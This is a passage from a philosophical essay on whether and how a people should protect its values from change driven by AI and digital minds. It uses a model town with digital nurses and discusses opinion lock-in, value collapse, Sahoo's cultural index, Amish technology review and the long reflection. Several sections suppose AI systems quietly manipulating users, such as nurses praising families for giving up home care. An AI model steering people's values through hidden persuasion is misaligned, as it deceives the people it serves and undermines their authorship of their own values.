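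This is a reason to delay changes that are hard to undo and to let the others go ahead, but it is incomplete because the gains and losses from waiting fall on different people. Those whom the old values harm continue to be harmed during the delay, and they often have the least influence over how long it lasts. In his 1963 letter from Birmingham jail, Martin Luther King complained that the word "wait", as Black Americans heard it, had almost always meant "never".

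People can often relieve the harm before they settle the argument. The town could immediately hire nurses for everyone in pain, and spend the next thirty years arguing about whether families still owe the dying anything. That isn't possible when the custom itself is the harm, as with slavery. In such cases, the victims' own claims should override the waiting period.

A ban on manipulation would slow change less than a general delay would. The town loses only the time that secret influence would have saved over open argument. Open argument can work quickly, as the public pledges against footbinding did. AI may make it quicker still, since the systems Hackenburg and colleagues tested were more persuasive than champion debaters. If so, people with a good case have less and less excuse for hiding it. But when a persuader could win just as easily with a bad case, people also need time to hear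 competing arguments, and this will slow some good changes. The objection is right about that, and no rule about process seems able to prevent it entirely.

### Keeping something because it is one's own, or because it exists

Jeffers (2015), in *The Ethics and Politics of Cultural Preservation*, argues that people may deliberately preserve their culture's content so that their group continues to exist, and that doing so is praiseworthy. He defends this against Waldron and Scheffler's charges that such preservation is inauthentic or incoherent. He also thinks preservation can be an obligation when it is part of resistance to colonialism or racism.

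This fits with Habermas's objection better than one might expect, because someone who keeps up a custom to help her people last has accepted it out of conviction, even if her reason is partly about the group. A family in the town could go on nursing at home for this reason without being confused about history. But Patten's limits still apply, so this reason doesn't entitle the family to make an unwilling neighbour continue.

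The argument from resistance also has a drawback, because resistance can preserve harmful customs. Foreign domination of the Kikuyu was wrong and resisting it was reasonable, but girls were harmed when the Kikuyu defended female circumcision against the Scottish mission. A people that resented digital minds might likewise hold on to its worst customs.

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to keep something intrinsically valuable even when they could replace it with something somewhat better. Most people would not let a museum burn an old painting to make room for a slightly better new one. Even Scheffler partly agrees. Matthes (2016), reviewing the ethics of historic preservation, counts the belief that valuable things should last among our core commitments about value, and quotes Scheffler in support.

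If Cohen is right, the town had a reason to hesitate even if the new arrangement was better overall, since home nursing was a valuable practice that nobody could restore by decree once people had forgotten it. That reason doesn't apply to cruel customs, which lack such value, and a large enough gain can outweigh it, as a great reduction in pain probably does. It also favours whatever exists now. Thirty years later the new arrangement might itself be a valuable practice, and Cohen's reason would then count against going back. His argument therefore supports care about replacing valuable practices, but a people can't use it to judge whether its earlier changes were growth or corruption.

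### When contact does the freezing

Contact with AI could entrench existing opinions, contrary to the objection's assumption that outside influence brings new ideas and protection keeps them out. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest that language models learn people's opinions, repeat them authoritatively, and then learn from the same people again. Each side mistakes its own repeated views for independent support. Opinions, including false ones, then become more alike and harder to change.

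Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 people, who all want to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person takes a new, imprecise measurement every round and combines it with the AI's latest estimate. The AI combines everyone's estimates and announces the result. Two numbers describe trust. The first, λ₁, is how much weight the AI gives each person's reported confidence, where 1 means taking it at face value. The second, λ₂, is how much weight each person gives the AI's. Whether the group finds the truth depends on whether

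(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

is greater than 1.

This is because people's existing confidence goes to the AI and comes back to them multiplied by this product. If the product is below 1, the returning confidence shrinks each time, new measurements count for more, and everyone approaches the right answer. If it is above 1, the returning confidence grows each time, while new measurements add evidence only at a steady rate. Chance errors from the first few rounds then outweigh everything learned later, and the group becomes ever more certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the product is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, so five round trips multiply the original confidence by about a thousand.

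Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak, since with 100 people both weights need only exceed 0.1. But it is weak only because the AI adds up everyone's reports as though each were separate evidence. If the AI averaged them instead, λ₁ would be about 1/100 and the condition would become λ₂ > 1, so people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each voice less weight in a larger group. The model also leaves out conversation between people and gives the AI little knowledge beyond what its users report. It concerns a quantity with a true value, and there may be no true answer to what one owes a dying parent. For such questions, the model illustrates how a group could become unanimous and certain without learning anything.

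Qiu and colleagues ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played members of the public, and the same model played a trusted authority that could see all their opinions. The agents discussed four contested claims from a Reddit debating forum, including that population decline would be good for future generations. In a debate about whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring, opinions began in two opposed camps and were almost identical after 200 rounds. Opinions in all four debates converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, Qiu and colleagues had told the agents to consult the authority and how much to trust it. Because one model played every part, the convergence could also partly reflect that model's own leanings. The simulations demonstrate a possible mechanism, but not how people would behave.

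Qiu and colleagues also looked for the effect among real users in WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a website over about a year. The researchers extracted more than five million concepts from the conversations, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and picked out the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion. To measure diversity, they took random pairs of concepts and found the smallest branch of the tree containing both. The score is close to 1 if most pairs share only a branch near the root, which means people are discussing very different things, and 0 if the concepts are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, the score would be 0.5 if the smallest shared branch typically contained a thousand.

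The diversity of these value-laden concepts fell over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. Qiu and colleagues examined the three dates on which the site switched to a newer version of a model. If newer training data passes users' opinions back to them, diversity should start to fall faster on those dates. It did so on all three by their main measure, though other measures gave less consistent results for one of the switches. They also followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for differences between users and for changes over time. Version updates were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but the association was statistically significant on only two and narrowly missed significance on the main measure.

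These findings are weak evidence for the feedback loop. A new version differs from the old one in its abilities, manner and training data, and any of these could change what people ask about. A narrower range of topics in people's messages also doesn't show that their values have narrowed, since someone may stop discussing religion with a chatbot and still go to church. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't sure why the drops occurred. They propose randomised experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters what a chatbot says, which would separate the causes much better.

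### Values that somebody has written down

Contact could also freeze values through the instructions people give to AI. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value collapse" for replacing a rich value with a simple, explicit version of it, such as a score. A student who arrives at university curious about the world may come to care about her grade average instead. As she focuses on her average, she stops noticing what it leaves out, so she has fewer chances to discover that it was a poor summary of what she wanted.

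Ammann thinks AI will intensify this process. A firm that sorts job applications by hand sometimes meets a candidate who doesn't fit its criteria and realises the criteria were wrong. An AI system that applies the criteria perfectly rejects that candidate, so the firm doesn't discover the mistake. Explicit measures are still useful, because they let people compare and combine information from different places. Ammann claims only that they tend to narrow attention, and that people could offset this by finding other ways to notice mistakes.

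The town's digital nurses might work to a contract that lists pain, falls and hours of sleep. All three could improve every year while nobody recorded whether families still knew how to sit with the dying. The risk would be greater if the town tried to protect its values by writing them into a charter and instructing every AI system to follow it. Like Waldron's snapshot, the charter would fix one version of those values, and the AI systems would enforce it efficiently. Because every system would follow it faithfully, people would have fewer and fewer occasions to find out what the charter had got wrong.

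### Drift without digital minds

The economist Robin Hanson worries that human culture is going wrong even without AI. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will remove the old check on harmful customs, but Hanson thinks prosperity has already removed much of it. Peoples that once lived apart have moved closer to a single global culture, wealth and peace protect them from the consequences of bad customs, and their values change quickly for reasons largely unrelated to how well those values work. Hanson calls this cultural drift, and his main evidence is that birth rates have fallen below replacement in most rich countries.

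If he is right, keeping digital minds out would protect a culture that is already heading in a bad direction, and a people might do better to ask them for help. But he judges a culture by whether it can sustain itself, not by whether it is good. Lower birth rates partly reflect women's freedom to choose, and many people would call that growth even if it caused problems later. His argument does count against the idea that a people left alone chooses its own values, because nobody chose the drift. It also suggests that variety among cultures is worth protecting, since a mistake is harder to notice when every people makes it. If the whole world used the same AI advisers, that variety would probably shrink further.

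### Lock-in on purpose

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill considers a more deliberate kind of freezing, which he calls value lock-in: an event that makes one set of values persist for an extremely long time. He argues that values often depend on accidents of history, and he thinks slavery might never have been abolished if a few things had gone differently. Ruling groups have also entrenched an outlook for centuries. His example is Confucianism, which became the official doctrine of China's Han dynasty after several schools of thought had competed, and kept much of its influence for about two thousand years.

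Human rulers die, and their successors disagree with them. Like Bostrom and Shulman, MacAskill thinks that digital minds could avoid this by making exact copies of themselves, so whoever controlled the first very powerful ones could make their values last far longer than any dynasty did. This depends on the systems' goals staying stable over many copies and upgrades, which nobody has demonstrated. MacAskill would prefer a world that goes on exploring moral questions, and some writers propose a long reflection before humanity makes any permanent choice. He notes the paradox that a society may have to lock in some institutions, such as free speech and the freedom to move elsewhere, to stop people from locking in their values.

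The paradox also arose in the example of the town with the prophet. A society with no fixed rules could be captured by the first group able to make its own rules permanent, so the freezing objection is about how much should be fixed.

### Which protections the objection defeats

The objection defeats any protection that names the values to keep. A law against giving up home nursing would fail for the reasons Waldron and Habermas give, since it would preserve one year's version of the custom and take away the next generation's freedom to refuse it. An order that AI systems must always promote a people's present values fails more badly, because it would make feedback and value collapse more likely. A permanent ban on all contact also fails as a policy for humanity, since it would cut people off from critics who might see their mistakes and would do nothing about drift.

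A small people's refusal of contact is a different case, because the rest of the world would still be there to learn from, and the variety preserved by the refusal might benefit others. The refusal is defensible as long as members can leave and their children can reopen the question. Without those conditions, a few elders could use it to keep everyone else from changing.

The objection has little force against a ban on coercion and hidden manipulation, since honest critics can still argue for change. It also does not rule out public support for customs that people freely choose to continue, because paying for a family's leave does not force anyone to take it. Compulsory delay withstands the objection only for changes that are hard to reverse, and only if people harmed by the old values get relief in the meantime.

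Some fixed rules have to remain, including one that lets later generations reopen any question. These rules do freeze something, and a future people with better ideas about how to govern itself may find them a nuisance. The town could make them slow and difficult, but not impossible, to change. It might then lose them one day, but if it made them unchangeable, it would be assuming its own infallibility, which Mill warned against.

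## Arrangements that protect a people's authorship

A rule that keeps every question open needs somebody to enforce it, and the enforcer could use that power to settle questions instead. So for any protective arrangement, it matters who decides, which good changes it might block along with the bad ones, and how people could undo it. Most of the proposals come from work on other problems, such as the safety of a single mind or the far future of the species.

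### Safeguards designed for one mind

Besides stricter consent, Bostrom and Shulman suggest banning some kinds of mental modification outright. They also suggest that people use special interfaces or "guardian AIs" when dealing with extremely persuasive systems. A guardian would work for the listener and help assess what the other AI said. Until such defences exist, Bostrom and Shulman would restrict the use of the most persuasive systems. A digital mind could also protect itself by saving copies of its earlier states. After a modification, an earlier copy would review the effects and approve or veto the change.

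Consent is hard to apply to a whole people. The town could vote on whether to admit digital nurses, and it could make the maker disclose how the nurses advise and praise families. But nobody would have proposed a vote on giving up the duty to nurse the dying, which faded as a side effect of something people did agree to. A town could ask for a forecast of such effects before it votes, as governments do for the environmental effects of a dam, though forecasts about customs would be much less reliable.

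Guardian AIs would suit a people better, because every household could have one and could switch it off. But if one firm supplied every guardian, it would hold the kind of power that the guardians were meant to check. A cautious guardian might also warn its owner against good arguments as well as manipulative ones, since both can be unwelcome. These risks would be smaller if several makers competed and the guardians commented on what people heard without filtering it.

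Humans have no saved earlier state to consult. A people's nearest equivalent might be a neighbouring town that had turned the nurses away, but its residents would have their own loyalties. A written record would be more practical. Before the nurses arrived, a town could list the results it would regret, such as nobody under thirty having sat with a dying person, and read the list aloud ten years later. Residents could still decide that their parents had worried about the wrong things. Treating the list as a veto would give the earlier generation too much power, for the reason Yudkowsky's example of the Americans of 1800 illustrates.

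The advice to make few permanent choices early is easy for a town to follow. It could rent digital nurses and keep training a few human ones, though it would be paying for skills it seldom uses. Bostrom and Shulman also point out that people who disagree have reason to support a fair way of settling factual disputes before they know whom it will favour. For a similar reason, the town should agree on its terms of contact before anyone knows which side the digital minds will take on nursing.

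### An index of human influence

Sahoo proposes that governments measure how much of a culture humans still make, choose and take part in. His index is a weighted average of four scores, each between 0 and 1:

index = w₁ × production + w₂ × selection + w₃ × participation + w₄ × diversity,

where the four weights add up to 1. He gives no worked example, so the figures below are invented.

| Score | How to calculate it | Figures for the town | Result |
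|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 1 minus AI's share of the attention people give to each kind of culture, weighted by how much each kind matters | AI makes 60% of the stories and 20% of the music, and both matter equally | 0.60 |
| Selection | The share of choices about what people see that humans meaningfully oversee, weighted by each channel's reach | An app with no human oversight reaches 8,000 people, and a radio station run by humans reaches 2,000 | 0.20 |
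| Participation | Social time with humans divided by all social time | Three hours in every four | 0.75 |
| Diversity | The variety of AI output divided by the variety of human-made culture, with a maximum of 1 | Human work is spread evenly over four traditions, and AI output over two | 0.50 |

Sahoo measures variety by Shannon entropy, which rises with the number of categories and how evenly output is spread across them. An even spread over four categories has an entropy of 2 bits, and an even spread over two has 1 bit, so the diversity score is 1/2.

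With equal weights, the town scores about 0.51. If participation has a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the score is 0.655. If selection has the 0.7 weight instead, the score is 0.325. The choice of weights can therefore double the town's score. Sahoo would leave the weights to citizen assemblies and publish how they chose them.

If any of the four scores fell by more than a set number of points within a year, regulators would have to review the AI systems involved, and the companies would have to justify themselves. With a limit of five points, a score could fall by four points a year, and so by forty in a decade, without triggering a review. Sahoo also proposes fixed warning levels, which would catch such a slow decline if they were set before it began.

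A larger problem is that human involvement is not the same as authorship. A dictatorship with human censors and human propagandists could score close to 1 on every measure. The end of home nursing would barely affect the index. A town that spent every winter arguing with digital minds about the duty would have a lower participation score than one that never discussed it.

Sahoo would also set a minimum diversity score for AI systems. This rule, meant to keep a culture open, might fix part of its content. It would not favour any tradition, because entropy depends only on the proportions. If 70% of a town's own music is local ballads and 30% is foreign pop, AI music with those shares reversed still scores 1. But the rule would limit how far AI output could converge on one view. Suppose a town's human-made culture is evenly divided over a cruel custom, and the measure counts the two sides as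 separate categories. With a minimum score of 0.8, at least 24% of AI output on the subject would have to favour the custom. That might be healthy while a question is open, but it could also slow a reform like the end of footbinding.

The requirement would loosen as people in the town came to agree with one another, even if they agreed because AI had narrowed their culture, as Sahoo recognises. The assemblies would therefore sometimes have to reset the standard. They couldn't use the floor to determine whether a people had settled a question or merely lost interest in one side of it.

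### Assemblies that can refuse

The assemblies would consist of citizens chosen by lot, with places reserved for different cultural communities, ages, regions and economic positions. Regulators would have to follow the assemblies' mandates, although courts could overturn any that violated fundamental rights, and a community could opt out of a mandate that conflicted with its values. Sahoo wants minorities to have seats in proportion to their "cultural stake, not their electoral weight". He doesn't explain how to measure a cultural stake, and whoever measured it would largely decide who sat in the assemblies.

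Because the assemblies would move more slowly than AI, Sahoo adds a rule that no new class of cultural AI may go into use until an assembly has reviewed it. An assembly might ask whether a companion system's role fits the community's idea of friendship and family. It could then forbid designs that exploit loneliness, or require the system to refer very dependent users to other people. Sahoo offers a proof that a new class of AI causes no cultural harm while it waits for review. The proof works only because nobody is using the system, which means that nobody benefits from it either. A lonely widower would have to go without a companion system during the review, and he might not have a seat in the assembly.

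Mandates would come up for renewal, partly because Sahoo sees that asking for "the values" of a community could freeze a culture whose members disagree. He also accepts that organised groups might take over an assembly, and that a community might freely choose more AI influence, which would lower its score. He would respect that choice but keep it reversible. This seems right, so a low score should prompt a discussion but not decide its outcome.

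The framework comes from a workshop paper and is untested, and Sahoo calls its formal results proofs of concept. The nearest experience is with assemblies that only advise. In Ireland, 99 citizens chosen at random spent months considering the country's abortion ban and recommended ending it, and in 2018 voters agreed by about two to one. This suggests ordinary people can deliberate well about a deep change in values. But everyone else could vote on the Irish assembly's advice, and a binding mandate would remove that advantage.

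### How the Amish decide

The Amish, a Christian people known for refusing cars and household electricity, have reviewed new technologies for about a century. Nolt's *You hold the whole world in your hand* reports that more than 300,000 Amish lived in the United States and Canada in 2015, in nearly 2,200 church districts of about sixteen to twenty households each. Decisions are usually made by the district. Twice a year, before communion, its members review their Ordnung, a mostly unwritten code that includes rules about owning and using technology. Each baptised man and woman has an equal vote. The bishop cannot decide alone, but he manages the agenda, so he can delay a change or overlook one that is gradually spreading. Leaders may also allow something for a trial period, or wait to see how it affects another district, according to Amish America's *What is the Amish Ordnung?*

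The Amish judge a device mainly by what it would do to their community. A minister quoted by Peaceful Societies said he asks how new inventions "will affect us as a people". *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* (Emms) reports that leaders also worried that new technology might weaken people's sense of purpose. Nolt thinks the main fear is that technology makes individuals independent of one another. Many districts therefore let members use things they may not own. For example, a man may hire a driver but not buy a car, so he still has to ask someone for a ride.

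The telephone shows how the rules change. Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones in the early 1900s but gave them up in 1910 after gossip on the lines caused quarrels. Families then put up shared telephone booths at the ends of farm lanes. In the early 1990s, Amish builders began to use mobile phones on sites without landlines. Acceptance grew until the phones gained internet access, which many Amish people saw as bringing a forbidden thing into the home. Some districts Nolt visited chose a wireless box that connects to an ordinary cordless phone and can't send texts or go online. Members there who already had mobile phones gave them up. By contrast, the small church described in Amish America's *Six Examples of Amish Church Rules* (2024) allows electricity at home, word processors without internet, and basic mobile phones where work requires them.

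An Amish businessman warned young people in Lancaster that smartphones make people's choices private, so the community can no longer help anyone to choose well. His argument applies even more strongly to digital companions. A town can argue about a nurse whom everybody sees coming and going more easily than about advice that each resident hears alone at night.

This arrangement is hard on members who disagree. According to Elizabethtown College, members promise at baptism to obey the Ordnung and face discipline, and perhaps excommunication, if they break the promise. Relatives often stop eating or doing business with someone who has been excommunicated. The Amish baptize only people old enough to choose, and those who leave before baptism usually avoid this penalty. Scholars commonly estimate that about 85% of children from Amish families join the church. This is good evidence that the arrangement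 can last, but weaker evidence that those who stay prefer it, because leaving can mean losing one's family and livelihood.

Most Amish children also finish school at about fourteen. The United States Supreme Court allowed this in 1972, in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, and Justice William Douglas objected that nobody had properly asked the children what they wanted. The district's vote can block good changes too, since a girl who hopes to become a doctor will usually have to leave the community.

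The Amish depend on neighbours who make different choices about technology. Members of one strict group in New York State ask outsiders to make telephone calls for them. A small people can refuse a technology more easily when others nearby keep using it, but humanity as a whole would have no such neighbours.

### A long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and then spend a very long time working out what it values, a period he calls the long reflection. Humanity would wait until afterwards to make choices that could permanently fix its future, such as spreading through the galaxy. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, which would be 0.001% of humanity's history if it lasted a billion years. He would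 commit people in advance only to things that seem good on almost any moral view, such as better knowledge and more empathy. AI systems could supply arguments, and humans would judge them.

Hanson (2021), in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, objects that big changes seldom arrive as big choices. Many small local choices influence one another and, within a few decades, add up to a change that is enormously difficult to reverse, such as the end of home nursing. Hanson argues that preventing such changes for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war. People would grow used to a static world and come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could block it, and the reflection might last forever.

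In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker finds a similar problem at the start. Ending the risk of nuclear war might require a global government or one power with all the nuclear weapons, but people were supposed to postpone decisions like that until they had reflected.

*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* suggests that people might think less well during a long reflection. Trade, war and scarcity discourage false beliefs to some extent, and without them ideas might spread because they are enjoyable or win approval. The essay recommends reflecting while economic growth and the settlement of space continue. However, competition teaches people more about the physical world than about ethics, since conquerors and slave traders often prospered.

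Ord replied to Hanson in July 2026, in the discussion of Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*. He called Hanson's objection a straw man, because neither he nor MacAskill had proposed banning all new technology. They would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence, until the risk was low or people were sure they couldn't avoid it. Ord doesn't want a formal structure for the long reflection, which he sees as continuing the messy moral progress that politics, religion and philosophy have made over thousands of years.

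This answers the objection that the world would be static, but someone would still have to stop every company and government from taking a radical step, perhaps for thousands of years. It also leaves Hanson's small choices alone, since hardly anyone would classify a better nurse as a radical technology, so it would give a people little protection against gradual change.

The computer scientist Wei Dai, who wrote the post that Ord was answering, thinks time to reflect isn't enough, because people are overconfident about their philosophical ability and easy to manipulate. He also doubts that humanity could become safe first and reflect afterwards, since flawed people might end the process too soon or take it in a bad direction. MacAskill's plan to let AI argue and humans judge is vulnerable to manipulation, given how well AI systems already persuade people.

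In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill asks what society should aim for after superintelligence, whereas Ord meant the long reflection to come before it. MacAskill proposes a society that may not know its destination but has the wisdom and flexibility to steer towards a good one. This aim is easier to accept than a 10,000-year pause, but it leaves open who would steer. Humanity has no institution that could speak for all its peoples, and if the largest countries built one, it would probably debate in their languages.

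### Many communities and a right to leave

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) proposes a framework that doesn't require peoples to agree on values. He argues that people differ too much for one kind of community to be best for everyone, so anyone should be free to found a community with whatever rules its members accept. Nobody may force others to join, and members may leave. A community can be far stricter than the state around it, which would do little more than protect people's rights and settle disputes between communities.

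Under such a framework, one town could exclude digital minds, another could admit them only as nurses, and a third could let them vote. Each town could then compare its own choices with those the others were living under, which is one of the conditions for collective authorship. Nozick distinguishes utopians who would impose their ideal on everyone from missionaries, who try to persuade. The framework would allow honest digital minds to act as missionaries in his sense.

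MacAskill also values such variety. According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, he thinks fairly free migration would let people "vote with their feet". But migration can be a misleading sign of which society is better. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* gives the example of a society that raises no children and depends on young adults who grew up in a neighboring society. The first society would look better because people keep moving there, although it couldn't exist without its neighbor.

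Leaving also helps the person who goes more than the people who remain. If everyone who dislikes a town's rules moves away, nobody is left to argue for changing them, a point the economist Albert Hirschman made about organisations in 1970. Someone who has a sick mother or speaks only one language may not be able to leave. Nozick saw that children need to learn about other ways of life, but he said little about how to ensure that they do.

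The framework would fail if one community grew powerful enough to dominate the rest, and a community that can copy its members might gain that power quickly. A single company that advised every community could also gradually make them more alike. An authority would have to guard against both risks, and its own power would need limits.

### Protections that expire

In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, and that every constitution and law should therefore lapse after 19 years. He took the number from French mortality tables, which implied that half the adults alive at any time would be dead within 18 years and 8 months. In the model town, where 4% of adults die or leave each year, the same reasoning gives 17 years, because 0.96^17 is about a half. Madison replied that regular lapses would cause uncertainty and weaken respect for government. He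 added that the dead also leave improvements, and that the living can fairly owe something for them.

Quebec has used a protection of this kind for French. Canada's constitution lets a legislature shield a law from challenges under certain rights, but the shield expires after five years unless the legislature renews it. In 1988 the Supreme Court struck down Quebec's rule that commercial signs be in French only. The province then used the shield to pass a new law that kept outdoor signs in French only. In 1993, with the five years nearly over, it chose a milder rule that allowed other languages as long as French clearly predominated. A United Nations committee had criticised the law that year, so the deadline wasn't the only reason for the change. But the deadline meant the province had to reconsider the law whether or not anyone had campaigned for repeal.

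When a protection expires, the people who must renew it may already have changed in the way it was meant to prevent. A company that had secretly persuaded a town to trust it could wait for the ban on secret persuasion to lapse. Expiry therefore suits protections for particular customs better than it suits the ban on manipulation or the right to reopen a question. A people could keep that ban and that right in force and schedule a vote on whether to revise them. New York State asks its voters every twenty years whether to hold a convention on its constitution. In 2017 they voted no by a wide margin, and the constitution stayed in force.

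### Two arrangements in the town

Suppose the town had adopted the Amish review before the nurses came. It admits them for a two-year trial, and residents meet every spring and autumn to discuss what has changed. At the second meeting Marta mentions that her nurse praises her whenever she goes home to sleep. Four other families say their nurses do the same. By comparing accounts, they recognise a pattern none of them could have seen alone, and the town tells the maker to stop the praise or take the nurses back.

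The town would lack the vow and the threat of exclusion that support the Amish rules. A family that disliked a decision could hire a nurse privately, so the review could govern the maker and the public hospital much more easily than households. The review meetings might also be dull, and if only old people attended, the meetings would soon stop representing the town.

Suppose the town also pays for leave and training for anyone who nurses at home, and the payment lapses every 17 years unless a majority votes to renew it. If, as in the model, 3% of believers give up the duty each year and 1% of the others take it up, and only believers vote for the payment, about 62% would vote to renew it after 17 years. Only 44% would after 34 years, so the payment would end.

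But the payment could also influence the vote. If it made home nursing easier, so that 2% of each side switched every year, the share of believers would fall towards 50% without going below it, and every vote would keep the payment. The town would then be supporting a custom partly because its support had kept the custom popular. Unlike the nurses' praise, the payment would be in the public accounts, and anyone could argue for ending it. Marta's son, who was four when his grandmother died, could vote on it at twenty-one. He might well vote against it, but first he would hear from people who had sat up with the dying and wanted others to be able to.
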